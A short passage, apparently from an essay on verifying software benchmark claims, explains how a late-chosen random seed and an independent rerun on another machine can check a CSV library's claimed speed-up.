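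Another method is to let someone else choose the input. MLCommons gives submitters the random seeds for its inference tests only about a week before the deadline, so they can't prepare for the exact sequence of requests before then. A critic of the CSV library could pick a seed after the author has published the code. The author would generate a new table from that seed, run the benchmark and publish the sum of the column. Anyone could generate the same table and check the sum. A correct sum would show that somebody processed the new table, but not which program they used or how long it took.

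Only a run on someone else's machine tests the speed without relying on the author. If that run also gives a speed-up of 3, most users have little reason to care whether the original log is genuine. If it gives 1.1, the author and the tester can use the record to change one thing at a time, such as the version of library X, the number of threads or the table, until they find what caused the difference.
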